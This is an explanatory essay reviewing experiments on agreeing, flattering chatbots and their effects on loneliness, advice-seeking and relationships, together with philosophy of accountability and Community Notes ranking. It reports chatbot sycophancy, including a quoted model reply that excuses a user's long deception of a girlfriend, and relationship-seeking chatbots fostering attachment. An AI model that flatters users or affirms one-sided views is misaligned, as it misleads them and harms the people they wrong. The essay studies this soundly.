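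In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with a version of GPT-4o that either agreed with them or stayed neutral. People rated the agreeing version higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), but not for practical advice. Emotional and esteem support are the kinds that people mainly look for in friends and family.

In the third study, 592 participants each named the friend or relative they would normally go to, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person about the same problem would go. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood than the other group did (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

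Both effects were small, though stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. The study measured only predictions, so the conversations themselves might have gone well.

### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Chatbot users had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The topics concerned possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical approval could do some harm. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

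| Outcome | Agreeing chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (d = 0.06) |
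| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with others | No detectable difference (d = −0.03) |

By the end of the three-week study, people who used the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted throughout. The study's other three main outcomes (feeling understood by people, humility and self-ratings) did not change.

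The drop in satisfaction has attracted more attention, but it is weaker evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome rather than a main one. They measured many such outcomes, so one could differ by chance. They corrected for comparing several chatbots (p = 0.022 after correction), but apparently not for the number of outcomes. The result needs repeating in a study that makes satisfaction its main outcome.

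The drop is also small, equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower, and both groups were still fairly satisfied. The weekly ratings compare only the two chatbots, because people without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys. The ratings therefore cannot show whether the agreeing chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

In ordinary use the effect could be smaller, because few chatbots agree so consistently and few people discuss only doubtful decisions. But it could be larger for someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year, especially if the chatbot remembers them. The main results did not seem to depend on how strong people's social ties were or how much they trusted AI at the start.

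People may start to prefer a chatbot's advice even without extra flattery. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. The chatbot had no information about people in the first group, summaries of earlier conversations for the second, and a profile based on a survey for the third. Over the five days, people in the first two groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The third group's comfort with asking friends and experts did not fall. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from survey data seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so answering questions about relationships for five days might have been enough to cause the fall.

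### Why satisfaction might have fallen

Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeing chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for users of the agreeing one.

To test this idea, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

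indirect effect = effect of the chatbot on the gap × link between the gap and satisfaction

The agreeing chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.43 points, which indirectly lowered satisfaction by an estimated 0.079 points. Each point of narrowing corresponded to a drop of about 0.18 points in satisfaction. The indirect effect makes up 41% of the total drop of 0.19 points. The remaining 0.11 points were not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but they may still reflect a real effect, in which case something other than the narrower gap caused more than half of the drop.

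Even the 41% may not be a causal effect, because the researchers could not randomly assign the gap as they did the chatbots. Someone who falls out with a sister in the second week will probably feel less understood by other people and less satisfied with their social life. That would link the two measures even if nobody compared other people with the chatbot.

The researchers also analysed why people became more inclined to ask the agreeing chatbot for advice. Feeling understood by it accounted for 59% of the shift, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a good mood for 34%. The figures total 141%, so the explanations overlap, and the analysis cannot establish which matters most.

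People might instead have become less satisfied because the chatbot turned them against the people they had discussed, though the separate study of 1,099 people found no sign of this after one conversation. They might also have acted on worse advice. The agreeing chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots', and people were more inclined to act on it. If they did, some of their encounters may really have gone worse.

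### Acting on the advice

People seem to act on what chatbots recommend. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed these topics reported having followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that had talked about hobbies. For advice about relationships, the figure was about 70%. People also followed more than 60% of the advice that the researchers' automated grader classed as high-stakes.

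These are people's own reports, and some may have claimed to follow the advice because the researchers seemed to expect it. The advice was mostly sound. The researchers found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and a filter kept those messages from participants. The chatbot had no instructions to flatter anyone, so the trial cannot show how readily people follow advice that wrongly takes their side.

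Discussing a personal problem made people feel slightly worse immediately afterwards than chatting about hobbies did, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The chatbot's advice therefore changed what many people did, or at least what they reported doing, without making them measurably happier. Neither Luettgau and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues report asking participants' partners and friends whether anything had changed for them, though partners and friends would be the first to notice if participants were acting on one-sided advice.

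### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people chose the agreeing chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one, mainly for how it made them feel. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. However, each conversation lasted only three turns, and the preference might fade with longer use.

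Kirk and colleagues measured how a friendly chatbot's appeal changes over a month. Their British participants talked to a version of the Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied how hard it tried to build a relationship, for instance by joking, simulating emotion and showing an interest in the user. They did this with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside the model:

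new internal state = original internal state + λ × steering vector

With λ at 1, the chatbot was as warm and sociable as the study allowed. With λ at −1, it was cold and formal.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the difference was four points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended and, by the end of the month, about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23% of people came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that the relationship-seeking versions caused one extra such case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones.

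The attachment brought no measurable benefit and did no measurable damage to people's social lives. On a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, users of the relationship-seeking versions scored 0.04 standard deviations better than users of the cold ones (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). A month with a very friendly chatbot is therefore unlikely to leave the average person much lonelier than a month with a cold one.

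A chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with the user, so the trial did not directly test affirmation. But training a model to be warm can make it agree more, so the friendlier versions may also have flattered people.

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt slightly more understood as time passed, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeing chatbot. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that a similar feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The results may differ because the effect of being agreed with wears off more slowly than that of jokes and simulated emotion. But the trials also used different models, and many of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed British politics instead of their own lives.

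### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel better for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people also felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard seems to be an important reason. De Freitas, one of the researchers, told Stanford Social Innovation Review, "You feel the chatbot understands where you're coming from".

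Feeling better after each conversation with a chatbot may not make people less lonely over time. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 students in their first term at university did one of three things each day for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, which acted as a caring friend, some texted a randomly chosen first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

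According to UBC's news report on the study, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Students were in a less negative mood after using the chatbot, but it eased loneliness no more than the journal did. Those who had texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the other students' messages, but students responded in kind more often to a person than to Sam. Li suggests that people may also need to give support to feel less lonely, and that a chatbot that needs nothing cannot give them the chance. The experiment did not test this directly, and the human partner also lived nearby, was going through the same upheaval and could have become a real friend.

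The study is good evidence that, at least for students, even a chatbot that is an ideal listener is a poor substitute for a new acquaintance. It doesn't show that the chatbot was harmful, since students who used it ended up no lonelier than those who kept a journal. First-year students have plenty of people around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

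A trial of the companion app Replika also found neither benefit nor harm on average. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for 21 days, and the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Those who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. The researchers did not assign how human the chatbot seemed, so this link could be due to the traits of people who feel attached to chatbots.

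A chatbot designed to improve well-being may do slightly better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, found that students who used such an app became a little less lonely and felt they belonged a little more. The standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04, far too small for most students to notice.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

Surveys often find that people who confide in chatbots a lot are lonelier, more anxious or more depressed than people who do not. Some of this difference would exist even if chatbots had no effect, because lonely people have more reason to use them.

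A survey could make a helpful chatbot look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them use a chatbot for company, compared with a quarter of the rest. Then 100 of the 300 users are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has affected nobody. If it had helped 20 of the lonely users stop being lonely, 27% of users would still be lonely, nearly twice the rate among non-users.

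The same problem can arise in a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 who joined completed the trial. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

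Participants chose how long to talk. The average was about five minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who used the chatbot more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. This held after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable people had been at the start. Still, a breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT.

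The conditions that the researchers did randomise had less effect. The first version of the paper reported that people using voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text for the same amount of time. But voice led people to talk for longer, so groups matched on time are no longer random. The later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but no group went without ChatGPT, so the holidays or the season could explain the change.

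Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. Those who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

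The second link appeared with a single question about isolation, but not with a broader and more stable measure of social connection. The analyses were also exploratory. Folk warned 404 Media against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The first link, from loneliness to chatbot use, appeared with both measures and is more convincing.

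The risk may be greater for people with few friends. Stanford researchers analysed conversations from over 1,000 users of Character.AI, where people design characters and talk to them. People with small social networks who used the service for companionship reported lower well-being, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* adds that users who disclosed more about themselves tended to fare worse, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with better well-being. But people in distress have more to disclose, so this correlation does not show that disclosure harmed users.

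An experiment that takes chatbots away from people avoids much of this difficulty. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks with a control group of 319. Those who gave it up became less lonely relative to the control group (p = 0.028) and interacted more with other people. This is the best evidence so far that AI use can displace human contact.

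Participants gave up AI in general, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of affirmation. Someone who cannot ask ChatGPT about a spreadsheet, for example, may ask a colleague and end up chatting. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so they may have made a special effort to see people or expected to feel better.

The finding seems to conflict with that of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants spent as much time with other people whether their chatbot agreed with them or stayed neutral. But both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison would not show any reduction in time with others that comes from using a chatbot of either kind.

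## Can a system that mirrors its user hold that user to account?

People who spend less time with others may also hear fewer objections to their own behaviour. A friend might ask why someone forgot a birthday and stay distant until that person apologises. A chatbot can write the same question, but it is not obvious that the user owes it an answer.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson called feelings such as resentment and gratitude *reactive attitudes* because they respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives the example of a bus passenger whose toe someone painfully steps on. The passenger may well be angry, but would have little to resent if the bus had braked suddenly and thrown the other person off balance, even though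 the toe would hurt just as much.

Strawson thought that some people are exempt from resentment because of who or how they are. The Open University gives a child and an addict as examples. Others tend to take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* towards them, seeing them as people to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

Most people take something like the objective attitude to software. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its user may swear at it, but will probably reword the request or try another product. A system can also treat its user in a way that resembles this attitude. Someone who agrees with everything an angry uncle says just to get through dinner is managing him rather than taking him seriously. A chatbot that affirms everybody does much the same, even if it sounds respectful.

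Resentment also teaches people how their behaviour affects others. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that AI companions tend not to meet cruelty with anger or resistance. Users may then fail to see that they are being cruel, or come to think that cruelty is acceptable.

### The standing to make a demand

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, starts with the example of someone standing on your foot. That person might move for either of two reasons. He might see that you are in pain and want the pain to stop, in which case a whimper would be enough. Or you might demand that he get off. If he accepts your demand as valid, he also accepts that you have the authority to make it and may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls the second reason a *second-personal reason* because it depends on one person's authority to address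 a claim to another.

Darwall then imagines a man who takes care not to step on other people's feet but denies that anyone may demand this of him. He therefore doesn't recognise anyone's right not to be stepped on. A careful, polite chatbot could be similar, since following good rules does not make it answerable to the people it talks to.

Authority also cannot come just from good results. Darwall argues that we can never establish someone's authority to make a demand just by showing that something would be desirable for the world. Even if people in an experiment behaved better after a chatbot scolded them, they might not owe the chatbot an explanation.

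However, agreement can create such authority. In *from the second person*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Darwall remarks that the interviewer could not have sent him a long list of questions out of the blue. Once Darwall had agreed to the interview, the interviewer could send them "with the expectation (not just the prediction)" of an answer. A recommender only predicts whether someone will reply to a post, and its prediction doesn't imply that they ought to.

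### Three conditions

The work of both philosophers suggests three conditions for holding someone to account, though neither lists them. Whoever makes the demand needs the standing to make it. Whoever receives it must be able to answer by complying, giving a justification or apologising, which is why people don't resent a baby for crying. The recipient must also have something to lose by failing to answer, even if only another person's trust. Darwall quotes John Stuart Mill's view that calling an act wrong implies that the person deserves some punishment, if only from other people's opinion or their own conscience.

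Raising the stakes of refusal does not give a party the standing to make a demand. A gunman can make refusal very dangerous, but he has no right to what he demands. Accountability is mutual only if each party meets all three conditions.

| | Standing to make demands | Can answer for its own conduct | Has something at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the friendship |
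| Therapist | Yes, within the role | Yes, to the client and the profession | Yes, including a reputation and often a licence |
| Diary | No | No | No |
| Feed | No, though people who post in it may have standing | No, but the company can | Nothing for the software; revenue for the company |
| Chatbot | Doubtful | It can explain itself, but not take responsibility | Probably nothing for the chatbot; revenue and reputation for the company |

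The chatbot is the hardest case because it can say everything an accountable person would say. If a user complains that its advice ruined a friendship, it may well apologise. An apology normally commits a person to acting differently, but the chatbot may give the next user the same advice. This section assumes that present chatbots have nothing at stake, which would need revisiting if an AI turned out to have interests of its own.

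In a case Stanford University describes, a user asked a model whether it had been wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. In Darwall's account, a person who has been wronged has a special standing to demand compensation, waive it or forgive. The girlfriend could forgive the lie, but a chatbot has no authority to waive her claim.

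A chatbot could still tell the user that the girlfriend deserves an explanation, as a book or an advice column might. Darwall also allows people to make demands on behalf of the moral community, so a bystander may tell someone to get off a stranger's foot. But he thinks the authority to make such demands is shared by those who can hold one another accountable, and a chatbot does not seem to be one of them.

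A user might try to give a chatbot standing to hold them to account, for instance by asking it to insist that they stop smoking. But the user can cancel this arrangement at any time, whereas someone who promises a friend that they will stop smoking needs the friend to release them from the promise.

### Good relationships that are one-sided

A relationship can be valuable without mutual accountability. Parents cannot hold a baby to account, and a therapist does not usually ask a client for comfort. A diary meets none of the three conditions, yet it can help its writer notice a broken resolution. Darwall says that people are accountable to themselves as well as to one another, and a diary or a chatbot could help them hold themselves to account.

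Leuenberger similarly compares talking to an AI companion to keeping a diary. The conversation is all about the user, so it can prompt self-reflection, and people may find it easier to tell a machine about something embarrassing or traumatic. This is a benefit, particularly for someone with nobody else to tell. The lack of accountability becomes a problem mainly when the chatbot replaces people who would have objected, or when users mistake its approval for that of someone entitled to judge them.

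### Hearing one side, and starting again

A companion chatbot has only the information its user chooses to share. As Leuenberger notes, it cannot watch how the user behaves or discuss the user with someone else, so it is badly placed to correct self-deception. An assistant with access to its user's messages could draw on more, but usually only what the user lets it read. Therapists also hear mostly one side, but they remember what the client said last month, can notice contradictions, and may suggest that the client bring their partner along.

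The user can also close the conversation, delete it, change the chatbot's instructions or ask again. Suppose a chatbot objects to the user's conduct in 80% of new conversations about the same quarrel, independently each time. Someone who starts five conversations has a 67% chance of getting at least one reply without an objection (1 − 0.8⁵). People can also ask several friends, but friends remember the question and may talk to each other.

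### Messages that their targets never see

A feed raises a different problem, because it carries messages between people who can hold one another to account only if they see what others have written. If a post makes a false claim about nurses and the feed shows it only to people who dislike nurses, no nurse can object.

Suppose 200 people see the post, drawn from a population in which 1% know enough to correct it. The chance that at least one of the 200 knows enough is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the feed selects an audience in which only 0.1% know enough, the chance falls to about 18%. Someone who could correct the post still has to reply, and the feed has to show that reply to the people who saw the post.

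Feeds do not always keep critics away. X's formula ranks a post higher for viewers who are likely to reply, and these may include people who want to argue with it. Letting users choose what they see might keep more critics away, since the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from people's stated wishes mostly dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Such a feed would show attacks mainly to people who agree with them.

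### Who answers for the system?

If the software cannot answer for its conduct, the company behind it may have to. *Socioaffective alignment* helps to show what the company would be answering for. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, define it as how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user, as each influences the other. A long relationship with a chatbot may change both a user's goals and their judgement of whether it serves those goals, although AI developers have often assumed that people's goals exist independently of the system and that people can therefore judge whether it serves them.

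A user is less able to hold a system to account when the system has influenced the standards they judge it by. For example, a user may rate a chatbot highly for understanding them after it has gradually persuaded them that their relatives are unreasonable. The rating is sincere, but the chatbot helped to shape the standard the user applied.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that a relationship with AI gets its significance from the user's perception, and that it hardly matters whether the AI reciprocates. They observe that most people do not feel close to the algorithms behind their social media feeds, however much those algorithms know about them. Perception may well be enough for effects such as attachment or grief, but it is not enough for accountability. Darwall distinguishes genuine authority from authority that people merely treat as genuine, and a user can feel guilty about disappointing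 a chatbot without owing it anything.

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companies selling AI companions have a reason to encourage dependence, because dependent users bring in more revenue and data. A company can therefore profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the *engagement–wellbeing paradox*. They accept that a company's interests can partly match its users', since people value a good service, but think these interests diverge when attachment grows at the expense of well-being.

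Their argument is about companies' incentives, and they do not measure how often companies act on them. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have different incentives. That is a large omission, because most British adults who turn to AI for company or emotional support use these chatbots.

A company can meet conditions for accountability that its software does not. It employs people who can explain a decision, and it can lose customers. OpenAI answered for the flattering GPT-4o update by withdrawing it and publishing an account of what went wrong. When Luka changed the personality of its chatbot, Replika, upset users could at least complain to the company.

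But a company answers for a product that millions use, not for the product's part in one quarrel. The girlfriend in the unemployment case is not a customer and may never learn what the chatbot wrote. Whether companies have legal duties to people in her position is a separate question from whether companies owe those people an explanation.

### Friends as mirrors

*Cracking the mirror* (Lippitt, 2007) quotes the *Magna Moralia*, a work traditionally attributed to Aristotle, which compares friends to mirrors. Just as people need a mirror to see their own face, they need a friend, who resembles them, to see their own character. This kind of mirror shows faults as well as strengths, so a flattering chatbot would be a bad mirror by this standard.

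In 1998, Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argued that the mirror is the wrong image for friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, they thought the image overstated how similar friends need to be and made the friend too passive. They proposed that close friends are open to being directed and interpreted by each other. Lippitt retells their examples. In one, a woman with no interest in ballet goes happily because her friend Iris loves it. In another, Judy teases John about always needing to be right, and he starts to see himself that way. The teasing becomes a running joke and helps John to take himself less seriously.

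Iris wants to go to the ballet for her own reasons, and her friend goes because Iris wants to. A recommender might also introduce someone to ballet, but it would do so because it predicted that they would watch, not because it had an interest of its own to share.

A chatbot can come closer to Judy's role. In *Claude Is Not Your Friend*, Littlejohn (2026) recalls asking Claude for help managing time. Claude suggested changes to habits and phone settings, then added "you're trying to solve an anxiety problem with productivity hacks". Littlejohn had not asked for this interpretation and was dumbstruck by it. So a chatbot can be built to object, or at least to offer a view its user does not expect or welcome.

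How much this matters depends on why a friend's interpretation counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people do not accept everything their friends think of them. If they accept an interpretation because it is true, they could accept it just as well from a mentor or a stranger, and presumably from a chatbot. The encyclopedia suggests that friends may instead have a special claim to be heard because they are friends. John can also tease Judy back and tell her she has misjudged him, and she may change as a result.

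Replacing a chatbot with friends does not guarantee honest criticism. Cocking and Kennett argue in *Friendship and Moral Danger* (2000) that a friendship may lead someone morally astray and still be real and valuable. Lippitt cites C. S. Lewis's warning that a group of friends can shrink into a coterie enjoying its own approval. Still, someone whose friend encouraged a foolish decision can later ask why the friend didn't speak up, and the answer may have consequences for the friend.

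The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the mirror metaphor differently in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She argues that AI systems reflect the records of human behaviour and writing that developers train them on, including old prejudices, and that people may mistake this reflection for another mind. A sycophantic chatbot reflects one user's opinion back to them, but it can also reflect those wider records, as when it justifies a user's resentment with reasons drawn from millions of other people's complaints.

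### Perry's defence of friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks people need some of the disagreement that agreeable chatbots spare them. Perry's commentary, *In defense of social friction*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People misread and disappoint each other, so relationships involve friction. | Ordinary experience; hardly anyone disputes it |
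| Working through friction deepens relationships and develops moral understanding. | Indirect, from psychotherapy and child development |
| Sycophantic AI affirms people where others would push back. | Supported by comparisons with human replies |
| Affirmation changes how people judge a quarrel and what they expect of others. | Partly supported by experiments |
| Conclusion: relying on such AI can hold back people's social and moral development. | Not tested directly |

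Cheng and colleagues provide much of the experimental support. They found, for example, that people were less willing to apologise after a reply that agreed with them than after one that disapproved. There is less evidence about expectations, and most of it is the small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found over three weeks.

The argument depends most on its second step, which is also the hardest to test. People who report that quarrels strengthened a friendship are those whose friendship survived, and people who fell out for good might say the opposite. Some friction is harmful, as when one partner constantly belittles the other, so the claim is more plausible if it covers only conflicts that people manage to repair.

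In reviews of psychotherapy research published in 2018, a task force rated repairing ruptures between therapist and client as "probably effective". It gave a higher rating, "demonstrably effective", to empathy and to positive regard and affirmation. Affirmation can evidently help people, at least when it comes from a therapist who can also challenge them.

A chatbot might prepare people for friction. Leuenberger suggests that users can safely try out sides of themselves that they would be uncomfortable showing to others. Someone who dreads confronting a flatmate about unpaid bills could practise with a chatbot and then have a conversation they would otherwise have avoided. That would answer part of Perry's worry, provided the chatbot played the flatmate realistically. But if the practice felt so satisfying that it replaced the real conversation, it would add to the worry.

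### What would show a loss of moral skill?

The most serious claim is that people will get worse at dealing with one another. Vallor had earlier called this kind of decline *moral deskilling*. People learn to apologise or take criticism partly through practice, so a technology that removes the practice could weaken the skill. Myra Cheng worries about lost skills for the same reason. She told Stanford University that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people".

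Someone who wrongly decides that they owe no apology may still know how to make one, so a change of opinion about one quarrel does not show a loss of skill. To detect a loss, researchers would have to test what people can do without the chatbot's help. They could randomly assign people to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one or none for a year, then have each person discuss a real disagreement with a friend or partner. Judges who did not know which group each person was in could rate how well that person understood the other side, responded to criticism and made amends. The friend or partner could rate the same things.

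Participants would also need a test before the trial and another some months after it ended. The first is needed because some people are better at this from the start. If their performance recovered as soon as they stopped using the chatbot, they had probably picked up a bad habit or become less willing to make the effort. A lasting decline would be better evidence that they had lost a skill.

Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test skill in this way, so their experiments provide no direct evidence of a loss. The closest result comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, which found no effect on intellectual humility. But humility is only one part of moral skill, and three weeks is a short time for an adult to lose a long-held habit. A trial of adults would also miss any effect on teenagers, who are still learning how to argue and make up.

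## What reduces the mirroring, and at what cost?

Platforms, chatbot developers and lawmakers have already tried to reduce mirroring, although nobody has yet run the long trials that would show whether it erodes moral skill. Some of their methods work well at making systems mirror users less, but it is harder to show that they improve people's opinions or relationships, and most have drawbacks.

### Rewarding agreement across camps

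*Bridging-based ranking* promotes content that wins approval from people who usually disagree with each other, whereas a feed usually shows users the posts that match them well. The best-known example is Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and a program selects which ones the public can see.

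Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the program predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

rating = overall mean + user term + note term + (user viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The user term reflects how generous a rater is in general. The product at the end measures how well a note matches a rater's viewpoint, as in collaborative filtering, but Community Notes estimates this match to exclude it from the note's score. That score is the note term, the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint do not explain. A note can appear only if its note term is at least 0.40.

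Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either 1 or −1. Ninety raters with viewpoint 1 call a note helpful, and ten with viewpoint −1 call it unhelpful. The program then looks for values that satisfy

0.5 + note term + note viewpoint = 1

0.5 + note term − note viewpoint = 0

The note viewpoint is 0.5 and the note term is 0, so the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters rated it helpful. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% approval, would have published it. If both camps had rated the note helpful, its term would have been 0.5 and it would have been shown.

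A note that only one camp has rated also fails. In that case only the first equation applies, and many pairs of values satisfy it. The program chooses between them by penalising note terms five times as heavily as viewpoints, so it attributes most of the approval to viewpoint and the note term is only about 0.08.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the program learns whichever viewpoints best account for differences in how people vote, without being told who is liberal or conservative. X's version has a single viewpoint dimension, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so it may miss disagreements that cut across the main divide.

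### Better notes, but few and late

Twitter's own researchers found that bridging selected more useful notes than simple approval did. In a December 2021 survey, notes that passed the old approval rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, while notes selected by bridging made them 41% less likely. Republicans in particular found the notes selected by bridging more helpful. A second survey, with different notes, found a 26% reduction. On Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

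The main cost is that most notes never appear. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. One reason is that the program distrusts small numbers of ratings:

note term = average support × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 8.97)

Average support here means how far the ratings exceed what the raters' generosity and viewpoints predict. A note with average support of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the program's other main conditions. About a third of them had strong enough support but too few ratings.

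By the time a note appears, roughly 80% of the activity on a post has usually happened. If the note halves the remaining reshares, the post's total reshares fall by only about a tenth. Meta, which adopted a similar system, publishes 6% of proposed notes. It concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries. Laprevotte cites simulations suggesting that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep a helpful note hidden. Bridging also hides accurate notes if one camp refuses to accept them.

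The change may have affected the volunteers too. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared ratings from before and after Twitter introduced bridging in early 2022. A measure of how neatly the volunteers divided into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The same pattern held among volunteers who took part in both periods, although other changes on Twitter could have contributed. Volunteers seem to have become more critical of one another's notes but less predictable about whose notes they criticised, which may be a good outcome for a fact-checking system.

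Community Notes selects which notes to show, but it doesn't rank the posts in a feed. Ranking a whole feed by approval from opposing camps would be a much bigger step, and could favour bland posts that nobody minds. Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change by ranking hostile posts lower, which made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

### Asking people what they want

A platform could also rank posts by stated preferences. It cannot ask about every post, so it would survey some users, train a model to predict their answers, and add the prediction to the usual score:

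score = (1 − a) × predicted engagement + a × predicted stated preference

Raising a makes the feed depend less on users' impulses, but it can make the feed mirror their beliefs more closely. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, a feed based entirely on stated preferences contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side. Whether this is an improvement depends on which does more harm, anger or one-sidedness, and the experiments on polarisation give more reason to worry about anger.

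Another option is to let people adjust the recommender directly. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with 102 Americans in late 2021. Everyone voted 30 articles up or down. Half the participants could also see what the system had inferred about their politics and interests, and use sliders to change the political leaning and amount of news on each of 11 topics.

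The researchers scored each person's recommended articles from 0, for centrist, to 2, for strongly partisan. Among slider users whose recommendations started out moderately or highly partisan, the score fell by about 0.4. Among those who started near the centre, it rose by 0.15, while it fell slightly for similar people without sliders. Some people therefore used the sliders to make their recommendations less partisan, and others to make them more so. Each of these two groups of slider users had only about 17 people, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

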